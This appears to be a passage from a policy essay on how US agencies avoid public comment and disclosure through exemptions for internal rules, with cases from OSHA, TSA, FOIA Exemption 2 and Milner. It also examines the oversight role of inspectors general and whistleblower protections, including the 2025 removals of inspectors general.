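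*Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999) limited when agencies could skip public procedure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) planned to inspect about 12,500 workplaces with high injury rates. It offered to reduce an employer's chance of inspection by 70% to 90% if the employer joined a "cooperative compliance program", which required safety measures beyond existing law. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, argued that OSHA was creating new obligations without notice and comment.

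OSHA replied that it was only choosing whom to inspect, as the health department had done in the hospital case. The D.C. Circuit rejected this comparison because the health department had used inspections to enforce an existing standard, while OSHA was using the threat of inspections to get employers to accept a new one. Employers could refuse, but the court thought the program was voluntary in name only. The court had suspended the program early in 1998 while it considered the case, and it then vacated the program.

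I think the OSHA ruling is the most useful of the four for judging a claim that something is internal. The court looked at what the plan was designed to make other people do, even though a plan for using an agency's own inspectors sounds internal.

### What counts as personnel?

Fewer leading cases deal with the management exemption. In *Joseph v. Civil Service Commission* (1977), the commission, which then oversaw federal employment, had relaxed legal limits on federal employees' political activity so that they could take part in some local elections in Washington. It regarded this as a personnel matter. The D.C. Circuit held that the exemption did not apply, because the rule affected the city's elections as well as the running of the government. In its 1980 decision on Maryland's jobs money, the court cited the same regulation as an example of a binding rule that affected people's rights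 or interests.

*Stewart v. Smith* had the opposite outcome. The federal Bureau of Prisons refused to consider applicants over 34 for jobs in its prisons. A rejected applicant argued that the bureau should have sought public comments first. The D.C. Circuit ruled that a hiring policy was a personnel matter and therefore exempt.

These rulings are hard to reconcile under a test that looks only at a rule's effects. A person whom the bureau will not hire because of age suffers at least as much as a voter who finds a few more candidates on the ballot, and both are outside the agency. The rulings are better explained by the fact that hiring is central to running any organization, while local elections are not. On that view, whether the exemption applies depends largely on the rule's subject, and the rule's effects matter mainly when they fall outside the activity that the exemption was meant to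 protect.

This approach makes some sense, since an agency could hardly function if it had to seek public comment on every hiring standard that disappointed some applicants. But it means an agency can sometimes seriously affect outsiders and still use the management exemption, which removes more public rights than any other exemption.

### Airport body scanners

The body scanner case tested how quickly courts could correct a mistaken classification that affected a huge number of people. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), tried out scanners that could see through passengers' clothes, then in 2010 made them a normal part of airport screening without notice and comment. Passengers could choose a pat-down instead. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, challenged the decision in *EPIC v. DHS*.

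| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May 2009 | EPIC and other groups asked the government to hold a public rulemaking on the scanners. The TSA did not start one |
| Early 2010 | The TSA decided to use the scanners for ordinary screening across the country |
| July 2010 | EPIC asked the D.C. Circuit to review the decision |
| End of 2010 | The TSA had 486 scanners at 78 airports |
| July 15, 2011 | The court ruled that the TSA should have used notice and comment, but let the scans continue |
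| September 2012 | The court declined to force the TSA to act, expecting a proposal by the end of March 2013 |
| March 26, 2013 | The TSA published a proposed rule |
| October 2015 | In a case that other groups had brought, the court ordered the TSA to provide a schedule for finishing |
| March 3, 2016 | The TSA published the final rule |

The TSA had argued that the change was procedural because passengers already had to go through a checkpoint and could not bring weapons onto a plane, and the scanner was only a new way of checking. The court replied that this description was too abstract. A scanner that produces an image of a person's body intrudes on privacy in a way that a metal detector does not, and few procedures affect so many people so directly.

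The government had reason to expect this. The D.C. Circuit had listed examples of binding rules in a footnote to the Maryland case. One example, from a trial court's 1974 ruling, was a memo approving X-ray machines for carry-on bags at airports. The TSA was applying a similar technology to passengers' bodies.

The court left the scanner policy in place because it didn't want to interrupt airport security. It told the TSA to act promptly but set no deadline. The TSA then took more than 20 months to publish a proposal, and almost three more years to finish the rule. Passengers went through the scanners for about six years before there was a valid rule, more than four and a half of them after the court found the procedure unlawful.

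Notice and comment caused only a small part of this delay. The comment period took up 90 days of the nearly 56 months between the ruling and the final rule. The TSA needed more time to consider over 5,000 comments, but it also had little reason to hurry because it could use the scanners throughout. It would probably have moved faster if the court had set a date for suspending the policy unless the agency had finished a rule.

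The most important improvement in privacy came from Congress, not from the public comments. A law it passed in 2012 required software that showed a generic outline instead of an image of the passenger's body. In 2013, long before it finished the rule, the TSA removed the scanners that could not meet this requirement. In December 2015, while the rule was still pending, the agency announced that it could require some passengers to go through a scanner even if they asked for a pat-down.

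The final rule in 2016 largely confirmed what the TSA was already doing. By then it had bought the machines, trained its staff and redesigned its checkpoints, which made any other outcome unlikely. The agency was much freer to change its plans in 2010. Comments then might have persuaded it to wait for the privacy software before expanding, though it is impossible to know whether they would have.

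Public procedure came late in the Maryland case too. The Labor Department applied its adjustment in January 1975, and the court did not rule until 1980. EPIC and Maryland knew about the decisions they challenged because passengers can see body scanners and Maryland eventually heard about the telegram. The courts could not have corrected either decision if the agencies had kept it completely secret, and agencies did have some power to keep internal rules from the public.

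### Subject and effects in the same law

Congress addressed internal rules again in the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, before the rules take effect. Congress can then cancel a rule by passing a resolution, if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

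The law has its own exemptions for internal matters. Section 804(3)(B) exempts "any rule relating to agency management or personnel". Section 804(3)(C) exempts a rule of agency organization, procedure or practice, but only if it "does not substantially affect the rights or obligations of non-agency parties".

So Congress limited one exemption by a rule's subject and the other by its effects, in adjacent clauses. Courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate. An agency could therefore argue that a personnel rule never has to go to Congress, even if it greatly affects the public. On this reading, the prison bureau's age limit would be exempt. The political activity rule in *Joseph* might be too, although the D.C. Circuit had refused to exempt it from notice and comment.

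The effects clause makes this exemption narrower than the one in the 1946 law, at least as the court read that law in JEM's case. The FCC's hard look rules were procedural enough to be exempt from notice and comment, but they may still have substantially affected the rights of applicants, who could lose their chance at a license over a mistake. If so, the FCC would have to submit a similar rule to Congress today.

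A test based on a rule's subject is easier to apply than one based on its effects, because an agency's lawyer can usually tell whether a rule is about personnel but may have to guess whether its effects on outsiders are substantial. The subject test is also easier to exploit, because a rule's subject depends on how broadly the agency describes it. The TSA described its scanners as a way of running a checkpoint, and a court that looked only at the subject might have accepted that description.

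ACUS's *The Procedural and Practice Rule Exemption from the APA Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Requirements* (1992) had already proposed combining the two approaches for procedural rules. To be exempt, a rule would have to concern only how the agency operates or deals with the public. It also could not significantly affect the conduct or interests that the agency regulates, or change who is eligible for a government program. ACUS advised agencies to seek comments voluntarily even on exempt rules, unless the costs outweighed the benefits.

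This test is better than one based on subject or effects alone, because an agency has to satisfy both parts. It would have helped in Maryland's case, where the method looked technical but determined the amount of money. But people could still disagree about what "significantly" means, and the agency would still be the first to decide. According to the notes to the 1992 recommendation, there had been less debate about what counts as a rule of organization, so the uncertainty was mostly about procedure and practice.

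### How often did agencies skip public comment?

In a December 2012 report (GAO-13-21), the Government Accountability Office estimated that agencies had used exemptions to issue about 35% of major rules and about 44% of other rules without first publishing a proposal between 2003 and 2010. Major rules are mostly those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million.

When agencies issued rules without a proposal, they most often cited good cause rather than the internal exemptions. They cited it for 77% of these rules that were major and 61% of those that were not. Sometimes Congress had set a deadline that left little time, or had told the agency exactly what to do.

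GAO's figures may understate the importance of the internal exemptions, because GAO studied only published final rules. An agency that treats a decision as internal may never publish it, and GAO would then not count it. A study like this would have missed the Labor Department's telegram to its regional office, for example. The figures measure how often agencies openly skipped a step, and good cause is the exemption that requires agencies to disclose that they are doing so.

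GAO also found that agencies asked for comments after issuing 77 of the 123 major rules in its sample that had no proposal. For 26 of those 77, the agency neither issued a follow-up rule nor otherwise responded to the comments. Late comments are better than none, but an agency has less reason to read them once its rule is in force, as the scanner case also suggests.

### Does public procedure slow agencies down?

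The strongest reason to keep the exemptions broad is that public procedure takes time and money. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that notice and comment had become much slower and more rigid than Congress intended. Judges demanded detailed justifications, and Congress and the White House had required more analyses. He warned that agencies were responding by avoiding rules altogether or making policy through less formal documents.

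If that is right, narrowing an exemption can backfire. An agency that has to seek comments on its internal instructions might stop writing them down and leave decisions to individual officials. Outsiders would then have less to read and challenge. Reviewers using the health department's 70-page manual at least had instructions to treat hospitals consistently.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim about delay in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using records of thousands of federal rules. They found that agencies still issued many rules, most of them fairly quickly, and that delay was less serious and less widespread than many scholars believed. Additional procedures did not generally cause the long delays that McGarity's argument predicts.

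Their evidence is broader than McGarity's, which came largely from particular agencies and cases. But rulemaking records cannot easily show the rules an agency never started because the process looked too hard, or the policies it put into a manual instead, and this is where McGarity's argument is strongest. Agencies could therefore quickly finish the rules they propose and still avoid proposing difficult ones.

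Neither work directly measures the burden of applying public procedure to internal matters. Agencies make far more decisions about staff, schedules and inspections than they make public rules, so even a short procedure would be a large burden if it covered all of them. Some internal decisions, such as a change to the vacation policy, don't need 30 days' notice. The burden of narrowing the exemptions would depend on how many decisions lost their exemption and how much effort each one then required. Publishing a short notice and reading the replies takes fairly little effort. Most of the burden that McGarity described came from requirements that judges, Congress and presidents had added since 1946.

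## When could agencies keep internal rules secret?

An agency that skips notice and comment may still have to publish the rule it adopts. Outsiders can then read the rule, complain about it and sue. To keep a rule secret, an agency needs a separate exemption. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempted "any matter relating solely to the internal management of an agency". Agencies stretched that exemption until Congress replaced it in 1966. Lower courts later stretched the replacement, and the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2011.

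### From internal management to personnel rules

Agencies withheld much more than the Justice Department's 1947 manual had suggested. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), they used the exemption to block access to "masses of documents". The opinion gives no count for those years and relies on Congress's belief that agencies had withheld too much.

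Congress responded with the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966. An agency must now hand over a record on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 2 replaced the old internal-management clause and covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency".

Congress meant the new wording to be narrower, but its two houses explained it in opposite ways. The Senate's report gave rules about parking, lunch hours and sick leave as examples of what agencies could withhold. The House's report said that the exemption covered manuals for government investigators but not employee relations. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* notes that the two houses never reconciled these accounts. The difference mattered to the public because an investigator's manual can determine how the government treats the people it investigates,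 whereas a parking rule affects almost nobody outside an agency.

### The Air Force Academy's honor code

The Supreme Court took up the conflict in *Department of the Air Force v. Rose* (1976). Cadets at the Air Force Academy pledge not to lie, steal or cheat, or to tolerate anyone who does. A board of eight heard cases of suspected violations and could find a cadet guilty only by unanimous vote. The academy circulated summaries of the cases to its faculty and administrators.

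Michael Rose, a graduate of the academy and an editor of the New York University Law Review, requested the summaries for research, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of the Air Force v. Rose*. The Air Force refused. The trial judge agreed that Exemption 2 covered the summaries even with the names removed, and ruled without asking to see them.

The Supreme Court disagreed and sided with the Senate's explanation. It reasoned that Exemption 2 mainly spares agencies from having to assemble records the public could not reasonably be expected to care about. The Court found that how the military disciplines its future officers had more than "merely internal significance". It left it to trial judges to examine the summaries privately and remove names.

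On this view the exemption exists to save agencies work, so an agency loses little if a court orders it to release a record. But the Court said its reading applied "at least" where disclosure would not risk helping people get around an agency's regulations. It did not say what should happen where that risk exists.

### How Crooker created "High 2"

The D.C. Circuit answered that question five years later in *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* (1981). The bureau wanted to withhold parts of a manual that taught its agents surveillance techniques, because releasing them would help criminals avoid detection. The bureau would probably have lost under the Senate's reading, because the manual was not about employment conditions and people outside government had an obvious interest in how agents might watch them.

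The court let the bureau withhold those parts and set a two-part test for withholding records. A record had to be "predominantly internal", and disclosing it had to create a significant risk that people would circumvent regulations or statutes. The judges thought Congress could not have meant to pass a disclosure law that undermined law enforcement.

Lawyers came to call the trivial staff matters "Low 2" and the sensitive material "High 2". Agencies could withhold Low 2 records because hardly anyone would want to see them, and High 2 records because people might misuse them.

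Courts soon applied High 2 well beyond surveillance. They let agencies withhold blueprints of buildings that stored biological agents, documents that would help hackers get into NASA's computers, and agency credit card numbers. They also let a financial regulator keep its guidelines on settling cases secret, and the health department its guidelines for processing Medicare claims. Withholding these guidelines is harder to defend, since companies and patients have good reasons to know how the government will treat them. The Forest Service tried to use Exemption 2 to withhold the locations of birds' nests, but courts refused to allow it.

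Agencies' use of Exemption 2 rose 344% from 1998 to 2006, while their use of all exemptions rose 83%, according to figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen that the Supreme Court cited in *Milner*. Some of this growth probably came from reasonable caution after the attacks of September 2001, but official policy also contributed. *Freedom of Information Act Performance, 2012* (Moulton and Baker, 2013) says that the Justice Department under President George W. Bush specifically encouraged agencies to use the exemption.

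### The Navy's explosives maps

Glen Milner lived near Puget Sound in Washington State and worried about the safety of the area's naval facilities. In 2003 and 2004 he asked the Navy for data and maps about Indian Island, where it stores weapons and ammunition. The data specify minimum distances between explosives, so that one detonation does not set off the rest. The maps show the effects of hypothetical explosions.

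The Navy refused, saying disclosure would endanger the base and the surrounding community. Two lower courts agreed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, thought the information would show a terrorist where an attack would do the most damage.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2011 by eight votes to one. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "personnel", used as an adjective, refers to human resources, as in "personnel department". Exemption 2 therefore covers matters such as hiring, discipline, pay and benefits, and does not cover maps of explosions. The High 2 test left out the word "personnel" and added a condition about circumvention that is not in the exemption.

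Congress's later actions also counted against High 2. In 1986 it borrowed the circumvention test from *Crooker* but put it in a different exemption, 7(E), which applies only to law enforcement records. Congress would have had no reason to do this if Exemption 2 had already protected every sensitive internal record.

The government also argued that "personnel rules" meant any rules for personnel to follow in their work. Kagan replied that an agency acts only through its staff, so this reading would cover all its internal rules. The reading would have protected even more than the 1946 exemption, which Congress had replaced for being too broad. The same objection applies to any exemption based on who uses a document, because employees use nearly everything an organization writes for itself.

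### Was the secrecy justified?

The Navy had a serious case for secrecy, and the Court said it had no reason to doubt that disclosure would make it harder to store explosives safely. Residents could use a map of blast ranges to check whether their homes were at risk, but an attacker could use the same map to choose a target. But officials did not always judge the danger the same way. HeraldNet's *High court rules against government in open records case* reports that an official at a nearby submarine base had given Milner a map of the probable damage from an explosion there.

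Kagan listed other ways to protect the Indian Island maps. The Navy could classify them, even after someone had requested them. It could rely on Exemption 7(F), which protects law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the ruling but wrote separately to support this option, arguing that law enforcement includes preventing crime. The government could also ask Congress for a new law, because Exemption 3 protects anything that another statute makes secret.

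Justice Stephen Breyer, the only dissenter, thought these options inadequate. Agencies had relied on *Crooker* for 30 years, and courts applying it had still ordered disclosure when secrecy seemed unreasonable. Building plans, computer passwords and safe combinations are not obviously law enforcement records. Classification takes time and makes it harder to share a building's plans with the local fire department. Congress had recently found that the government already classified too much.

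Breyer had identified a real gap, since the public gains nothing from the release of the combination to a safe. But High 2 was a poor way to fill it. The circumvention test was not in the statute, so judges had little guidance on its limits. They disagreed about whether the risk had to be significant and whether to weigh it against the public's interest in disclosure. Agencies could use the exemption to withhold settlement guidelines as well as passwords.

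Milner did not get the maps immediately. In May 2011, more than seven years after the first request, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court, where the Navy could still argue for secrecy under Exemption 7(F) (*Milner v. United States Department of the Navy*, 2011).

### What agencies did next

Agencies quickly stopped using Exemption 2 for most purposes. The Department of Justice's *Summary of Annual FOIA Reports for Fiscal Year 2011* gives the number of times agencies cited it, along with Exemption 5, which protects certain internal communications, such as legal advice and policy drafts:

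| Fiscal year | Exemption 2 | Exemption 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 79,544 | 82,702 |
| 2010 | 64,261 | 64,668 |
| 2011 | 24,440 | 56,267 |

The department attributed the 2011 drop largely to *Milner*. Use of Exemption 2 had already fallen 19% the year before, which Moulton and Baker link to a policy change under President Barack Obama. But the 2011 drop was much steeper, even though the fiscal year began in October 2010 and the Court did not rule until March.

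Much of the material was still sensitive, so agencies looked for other grounds to withhold it. The News Media & The Law's *U.S. Supreme Court rules “High 2” exemption does not exist* (2011) described officials "scrambling for another exemption". The Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* advised agencies on possible alternatives.

The annual figures show little sign that agencies substituted other exemptions for Exemption 2 in 2011. Citations of all the other exemptions combined rose about 4%, slightly less than the number of requests processed. The pattern changed in 2012, when use of Exemption 2 fell by 92% at the 25 large agencies Moulton and Baker studied. These agencies' total use of exemptions rose by 26%, although they processed only 8% more requests.

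Use of Exemption 5 rose by 43% in 2012, and Moulton and Baker suggest that agencies were substituting it for Exemption 2. This is plausible, but use of Exemption 5 had fallen sharply over the previous two years, so part of the increase may have been a return to earlier levels. Use of Exemption 7(E), which covers law enforcement techniques, rose by 77%. The Department of Homeland Security was its main user, and the department processed 41% more requests that year.

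The clearest evidence of substitution comes from the Defense Department, which includes the Navy. The department used Exemption 7(F), the one Alito had recommended, only 20 to 30 times a year from 2008 to 2010, but 1,005 times in 2011 and 2,476 times in 2012.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2012, Congress also let the Defense Department withhold security information about its critical infrastructure, expressly including information on explosives safety. The department must first decide that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for secrecy. It must put that decision and its basis in writing and make both available on request. This is a better design than High 2, because Congress named the kind of information it wanted to protect and the department has to give its reasons.

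In fiscal year 2025, Exemption 2 made up 0.11% of all exemption citations, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), down from about 14% in 2010. Exemption 7(E)'s share grew from about 13% in 2011 to 23% in 2025. *Milner* can explain only part of that growth, since Homeland Security's share of all requests also more than doubled over the period.

Agencies that switched to another exemption did not always succeed. In a 2011 case about terrorist watch lists and no-fly lists, the government conceded that Exemption 2 no longer applied. The judge also rejected Exemption 7(E) for much of the material and ordered the release of some records, but later reconsidered part of the decision. In 2012 another judge rejected Exemption 2 for maps of the areas that would flood if certain dams failed, but allowed the agency to withhold them under three other exemptions.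 Under the narrower exemptions, agencies at least had to show that a record was of a particular kind or that its release would cause a particular harm. Citation counts do not measure how much more the public got to read as a result.

### Excused from comment but not from disclosure

An agency may have to disclose a rule even if the rule was exempt from public comment. FOIA requires agencies to publish some records without waiting for a request, including policy statements that have not appeared in the Federal Register, and staff manuals and instructions "that affect a member of the public". An agency that writes a manual for its inspectors without seeking comments may therefore still have to publish it, except for any parts that a FOIA exemption protects.

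In 1987 the D.C. Circuit let the health department skip notice and comment for its instructions on reviewing hospital admissions, but the hospitals still knew what the instructions were. A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had let the department keep its guidelines for processing Medicare claims secret under the High 2 reading. If a document qualified for both exemptions, the people it affected could not comment on it beforehand or read it afterward.

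Skipping public comment and keeping a rule secret also need different justifications. Seeking comments takes time, which is a reason to skip them for a routine change in inspection schedules, but not to hide the new schedule after the agency adopts it. To keep a document secret, an agency needs evidence that someone could use it to do harm. Even then, the agency can often seek comments on a policy without revealing its sensitive details. For example, the Transportation Security Administration could ask whether to use body scanners without publishing a list of what they fail to detect.

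Agencies must publish staff instructions that affect the public, but each agency still decides first whether an instruction does. In 2013 a judge refused to let the CIA use Exemption 2 to withhold training documents on how its staff handle information requests. That ruling came only after someone sued, and people are much less likely to sue over an instruction they have never heard of.

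## Who watched agencies where the exemptions applied?

Lawsuits were the main check on how agencies used their exemptions, but courts refuse to review some decisions. For those, the main checks are inspectors general, who investigate an agency from within, and employees who report what they see. Agencies also bind themselves with their own rules, which they can repeal.

### What courts would not review

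From 1978 to 1985, the Indian Health Service, a federal agency, ran a program for Native American children with disabilities in the Southwest. A small staff made monthly visits from Albuquerque, and by August 1985 the program was serving 426 children. That month the agency ended direct treatment because it wanted the staff to advise on a nationwide effort instead. After it announced the change in a memorandum to its own offices and the people who referred patients, some of the children sued.

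The Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993, on FindLaw). Congress had given the agency a lump sum for Indian health care and had never mentioned the program in a statute. The Court held that dividing up such a sum was "committed to agency discretion by law", so judges could not review the choice. It also held that the agency did not have to seek comments first because, even if the memorandum was a rule, it fell under the exemptions for rules of agency organization and general statements of policy.

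This was not an internal matter under an effects test, because the children lost their treatment. The Court answered that the memorandum had changed only what care was available in one region, not who was eligible for it. That difference would have meant little to a family in New Mexico. But judges did have real difficulty reviewing the decision, because Congress had set no standard that a court could use to call it wrong, whereas in the Maryland jobs case it had written a formula for dividing the money.

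*Second-Class Administrative Law* (Lawrence, 2024) argues that the Court invented the "tradition" of refusing review that it relied on. Courts normally presume that someone harmed by an arbitrary decision can sue, but for lump-sum spending they now presume the opposite. The ruling still allowed constitutional claims, and Congress could have protected the program by naming it in the budget. In 1984 it had restricted how the same agency leased buildings.

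The U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limited lawsuits against agencies for failing to act. The Bureau of Land Management had written in a plan for part of Utah that an area open to off-road vehicles "will be monitored and closed if warranted". Environmental groups said it was not doing the monitoring. The Court ruled unanimously that judges can order an agency to act only when the action is discrete and the law requires it. That includes meeting a legal deadline for issuing a regulation, but not fulfilling a general duty to protect wilderness or, usually, doing what the agency said it would do in its own plan.

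The plan still had some legal force, because a court could cancel any action that contradicted it. A court could therefore stop the bureau from opening a closed area, but could not make it monitor an open one. The Court warned that enforcing every such statement would lead to "much vaguer plans" and leave the public knowing less about what the bureau intended. This concern is sensible, but the ruling leaves continuing duties such as monitoring especially hard to enforce.

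A challenger also has to identify a particular action that causes it harm, which is difficult when the action is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad. They believed the government was probably intercepting their conversations with foreign contacts, but they could not prove it because the officials they were suing knew who the targets were and kept them secret. The Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four, calling the harm too speculative.

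### What inspectors general can do

An inspector general can examine a decision without having to show personal harm. Congress set up the modern system in the Inspector General Act of 1978. There are now more than 70 statutory federal inspectors general, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025). The president appoints 36 of them with the Senate's approval, and agency heads appoint most of the others. The law requires that they be chosen without regard to party and "solely on the basis of integrity and demonstrated ability".

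Inspectors general choose most of their own audits and investigations. The Act gives them access to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from outsiders, such as contractors. They cannot subpoena their own agency, so if it refuses to cooperate, they have to complain to its head or to Congress.

Inspectors general must report to Congress and the public every six months, and the law sets out what the reports contain. If they find an especially serious problem, they must immediately tell the agency head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. They can recommend changes but cannot order them. Reporting to Congress makes it harder for an agency head to hide a finding. Embedded evaluators at AI labs have no comparable legal right to see records or report what they find.

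The president can remove presidentially appointed inspectors general, but must first give Congress 30 days' written notice. Since 2022, the notice has had to include detailed, case-specific reasons.

Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* lists some of inspectors general's most important work, including reports on the CIA's detention and interrogation of prisoners and on the FBI's national security letters. These letters let the FBI demand phone and financial records from companies without a judge's approval and forbid those companies to tell anyone. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had misused the letters and had given Congress figures that were too low. The people whose records the FBI took could hardly have sued, because they didn't know it had taken them. Congress had required the review by law, so the inspector general didn't have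 to discover the problem unprompted.

### The fight over records

The 1978 Act entitled inspectors general to access "all records", but agencies disagreed about which records that covered. In 2010 the FBI began withholding some material from the Justice Department's inspector general, including grand jury testimony. Its lawyers argued that other laws kept this material secret and made no exception for an inspector general. Department leaders then granted access case by case, so the inspector general needed permission from the people under review.

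In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, largely agreed with the FBI. It concluded that the words "all records" were not clear enough to override specific secrecy laws on grand juries, wiretaps and credit reports. The inspector general could see such material for most reviews but not all. The reading was defensible, since Congress had written those secrecy laws with care. But it meant that the Justice Department had decided how much its own watchdog could see, and no court reviewed the decision.

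Congress reversed it in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016. Inspectors general may now see every record despite any other law, unless Congress has expressly limited their access. This rule came about six years after the FBI's first refusals.

The new wording has not ended the disputes. The Department of Homeland Security denied its inspector general access to at least eight databases, according to a letter quoted in Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability*. The inspector general wrote that the department's "intransigence is impeding a criminal investigation". Public Citizen is a critic of the administration, but the complaint comes from the inspector general. A clear right of access is much better than an unclear one, but someone with power over the agency must still be willing to enforce it.

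### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* reports that they learned of their removal from a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice or specific reasons. Senators asked for both but had received no response by September, according to CBS News.

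Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. The Justice Department argued that the president could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions" because the notice requirement and the removal power were in separate sentences, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported the government in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, arguing that the Constitution lets the president remove officials at will, with only narrow exceptions.

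There is also a practical case for that view, because inspectors general can open criminal investigations and ruin careers, so somebody has to be able to dismiss a bad one. Under the notice requirement, the president can still do this after giving an explanation and waiting a month.

On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had violated the Act but refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had fired. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her main reason, that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm". Had she reinstated them, Trump could have given notice and removed them again a month later. Government Executive (2025) reports that Reyes treated the missing notice as a violation of a statute, but not as an extraordinary situation that justifies a court order.

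That reasoning makes sense if the harm is a month of lost work. But the notice exists mainly for Congress, which can use the 30 days to find out why an inspector general is leaving and to object. The officials who sued could not base their claim on the harm to Congress, so the requirement was very hard to enforce, even after a judge had found a violation.

Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. In June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not require the president to have a good reason for removing commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the decision will probably reach members of most commissions that exercise executive power, though it leaves other officials' protections uncertain.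 Inspectors general never had this protection, so the ruling doesn't directly settle their case, but it makes trying to give them that protection riskier for Congress.

In July 2026, almost 18 months after the emails, Reyes told both sides to prepare their arguments for a final judgment. The Senate had confirmed a replacement at the Department of Veterans Affairs before the first ruling.

Inspector general offices have also shrunk. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found in July 2026 that the average office in a Cabinet department had lost more than 19% of its staff since December 2024. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that these offices issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. Eleven current and former staff told NOTUS that some new inspectors general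 had promoted the president and his appointees in ways that violated their offices' independence.

Those six months included a 43-day government shutdown, which probably explains part of the drop. The number of reports is also a poor measure of their quality. But the staff losses began before the shutdown, and many offices had no permanent leader. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* adds that the White House budget office withheld funding from the council that runs the website where inspectors general publish their reports and trains their staff.

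Executive Functions calls the belief that Trump has brought inspectors general under control "largely, but not entirely, correct", and gives Congress much of the blame. Congress could have held hearings, blocked nominees or withheld money when the notice didn't arrive. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* considers the more drastic solution of having inspectors general work for Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does, so that the president could not remove them. But they might then find it harder to get records from agencies they no longer belonged to.

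### Employees who report wrongdoing

Inspectors general rely heavily on tips from staff. Federal law has protected whistleblowers since 1978, and Congress strengthened those protections in 1989 and 2012. An agency may not punish employees for revealing what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law covers most federal employees whatever their job, although the intelligence agencies have a separate and weaker system.

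An employee who suffers retaliation can go to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such complaints. The case can then go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the employing agency bears the same heavy burden of proof that California's SB 53 puts on AI companies.

The case of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, shows that this protection is valuable but can work slowly. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned its marshals of a possible hijacking plot, then canceled their missions on some overnight flights to save money on hotels. MacLean complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, where an agent said nothing could be done. MacLean then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency restored the missions within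 a day.

The agency fired MacLean in 2006 for revealing sensitive security information. Whistleblower law does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", and the agency's regulations prohibited this one. Almost nine years after the firing, in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for MacLean, holding that an agency's own regulation did not count as "law" under this exception. Otherwise, an agency could have removed its employees' protection by writing a rule.

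Surveys by the Merit Systems Protection Board suggest that retaliation is common. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of the employees who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. Some may have mistaken an ordinary bad review for retaliation. But the surveys covered only current government employees, so they missed those who had lost their jobs or quit.

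The system also depends on a few officials. From January 2017 to March 2022, the board had too few members to decide appeals, and thousands piled up. In February 2025, Trump fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger. A judge ruled the firing illegal because the job required independence from the president (Fortune, 2025). An appeals court let the removal take effect a few days later, and Dellinger dropped the case.

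Whistleblowers could lose their own job protections as well as the official who investigates their complaints. The administration has argued that the Constitution lets it fire ordinary civil servants despite the laws that protect them. Furman (2026) considered this argument in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, the case of a federal prosecutor whom the department had fired by email without notice or a hearing. The judge rejected the argument in October, according to Wagner (2026) in *Judge*. If higher courts accept it, managers may be able to fire employees without giving a reason, which would make retaliation much easier to hide.

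### Rules agencies make for themselves

Most decisions inside an agency never reach a judge, an inspector general or a reporter. Gillian Metzger and Kevin Stack argue in *Internal Administrative Law* (2017) that internal rules and supervision can constrain these decisions. The rules include staff manuals, guidance, procedures for approving decisions, and the president's instructions to agencies. Officials treat many of these rules as binding, and supervisors enforce them, so Metzger and Stack think the rules should be called law.

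Their argument is strongest for routine work. A court could never have supervised every choice that the health department's manual settled for its hospital reviewers. Internal rules also apply before a decision, while a lawsuit usually comes after it.

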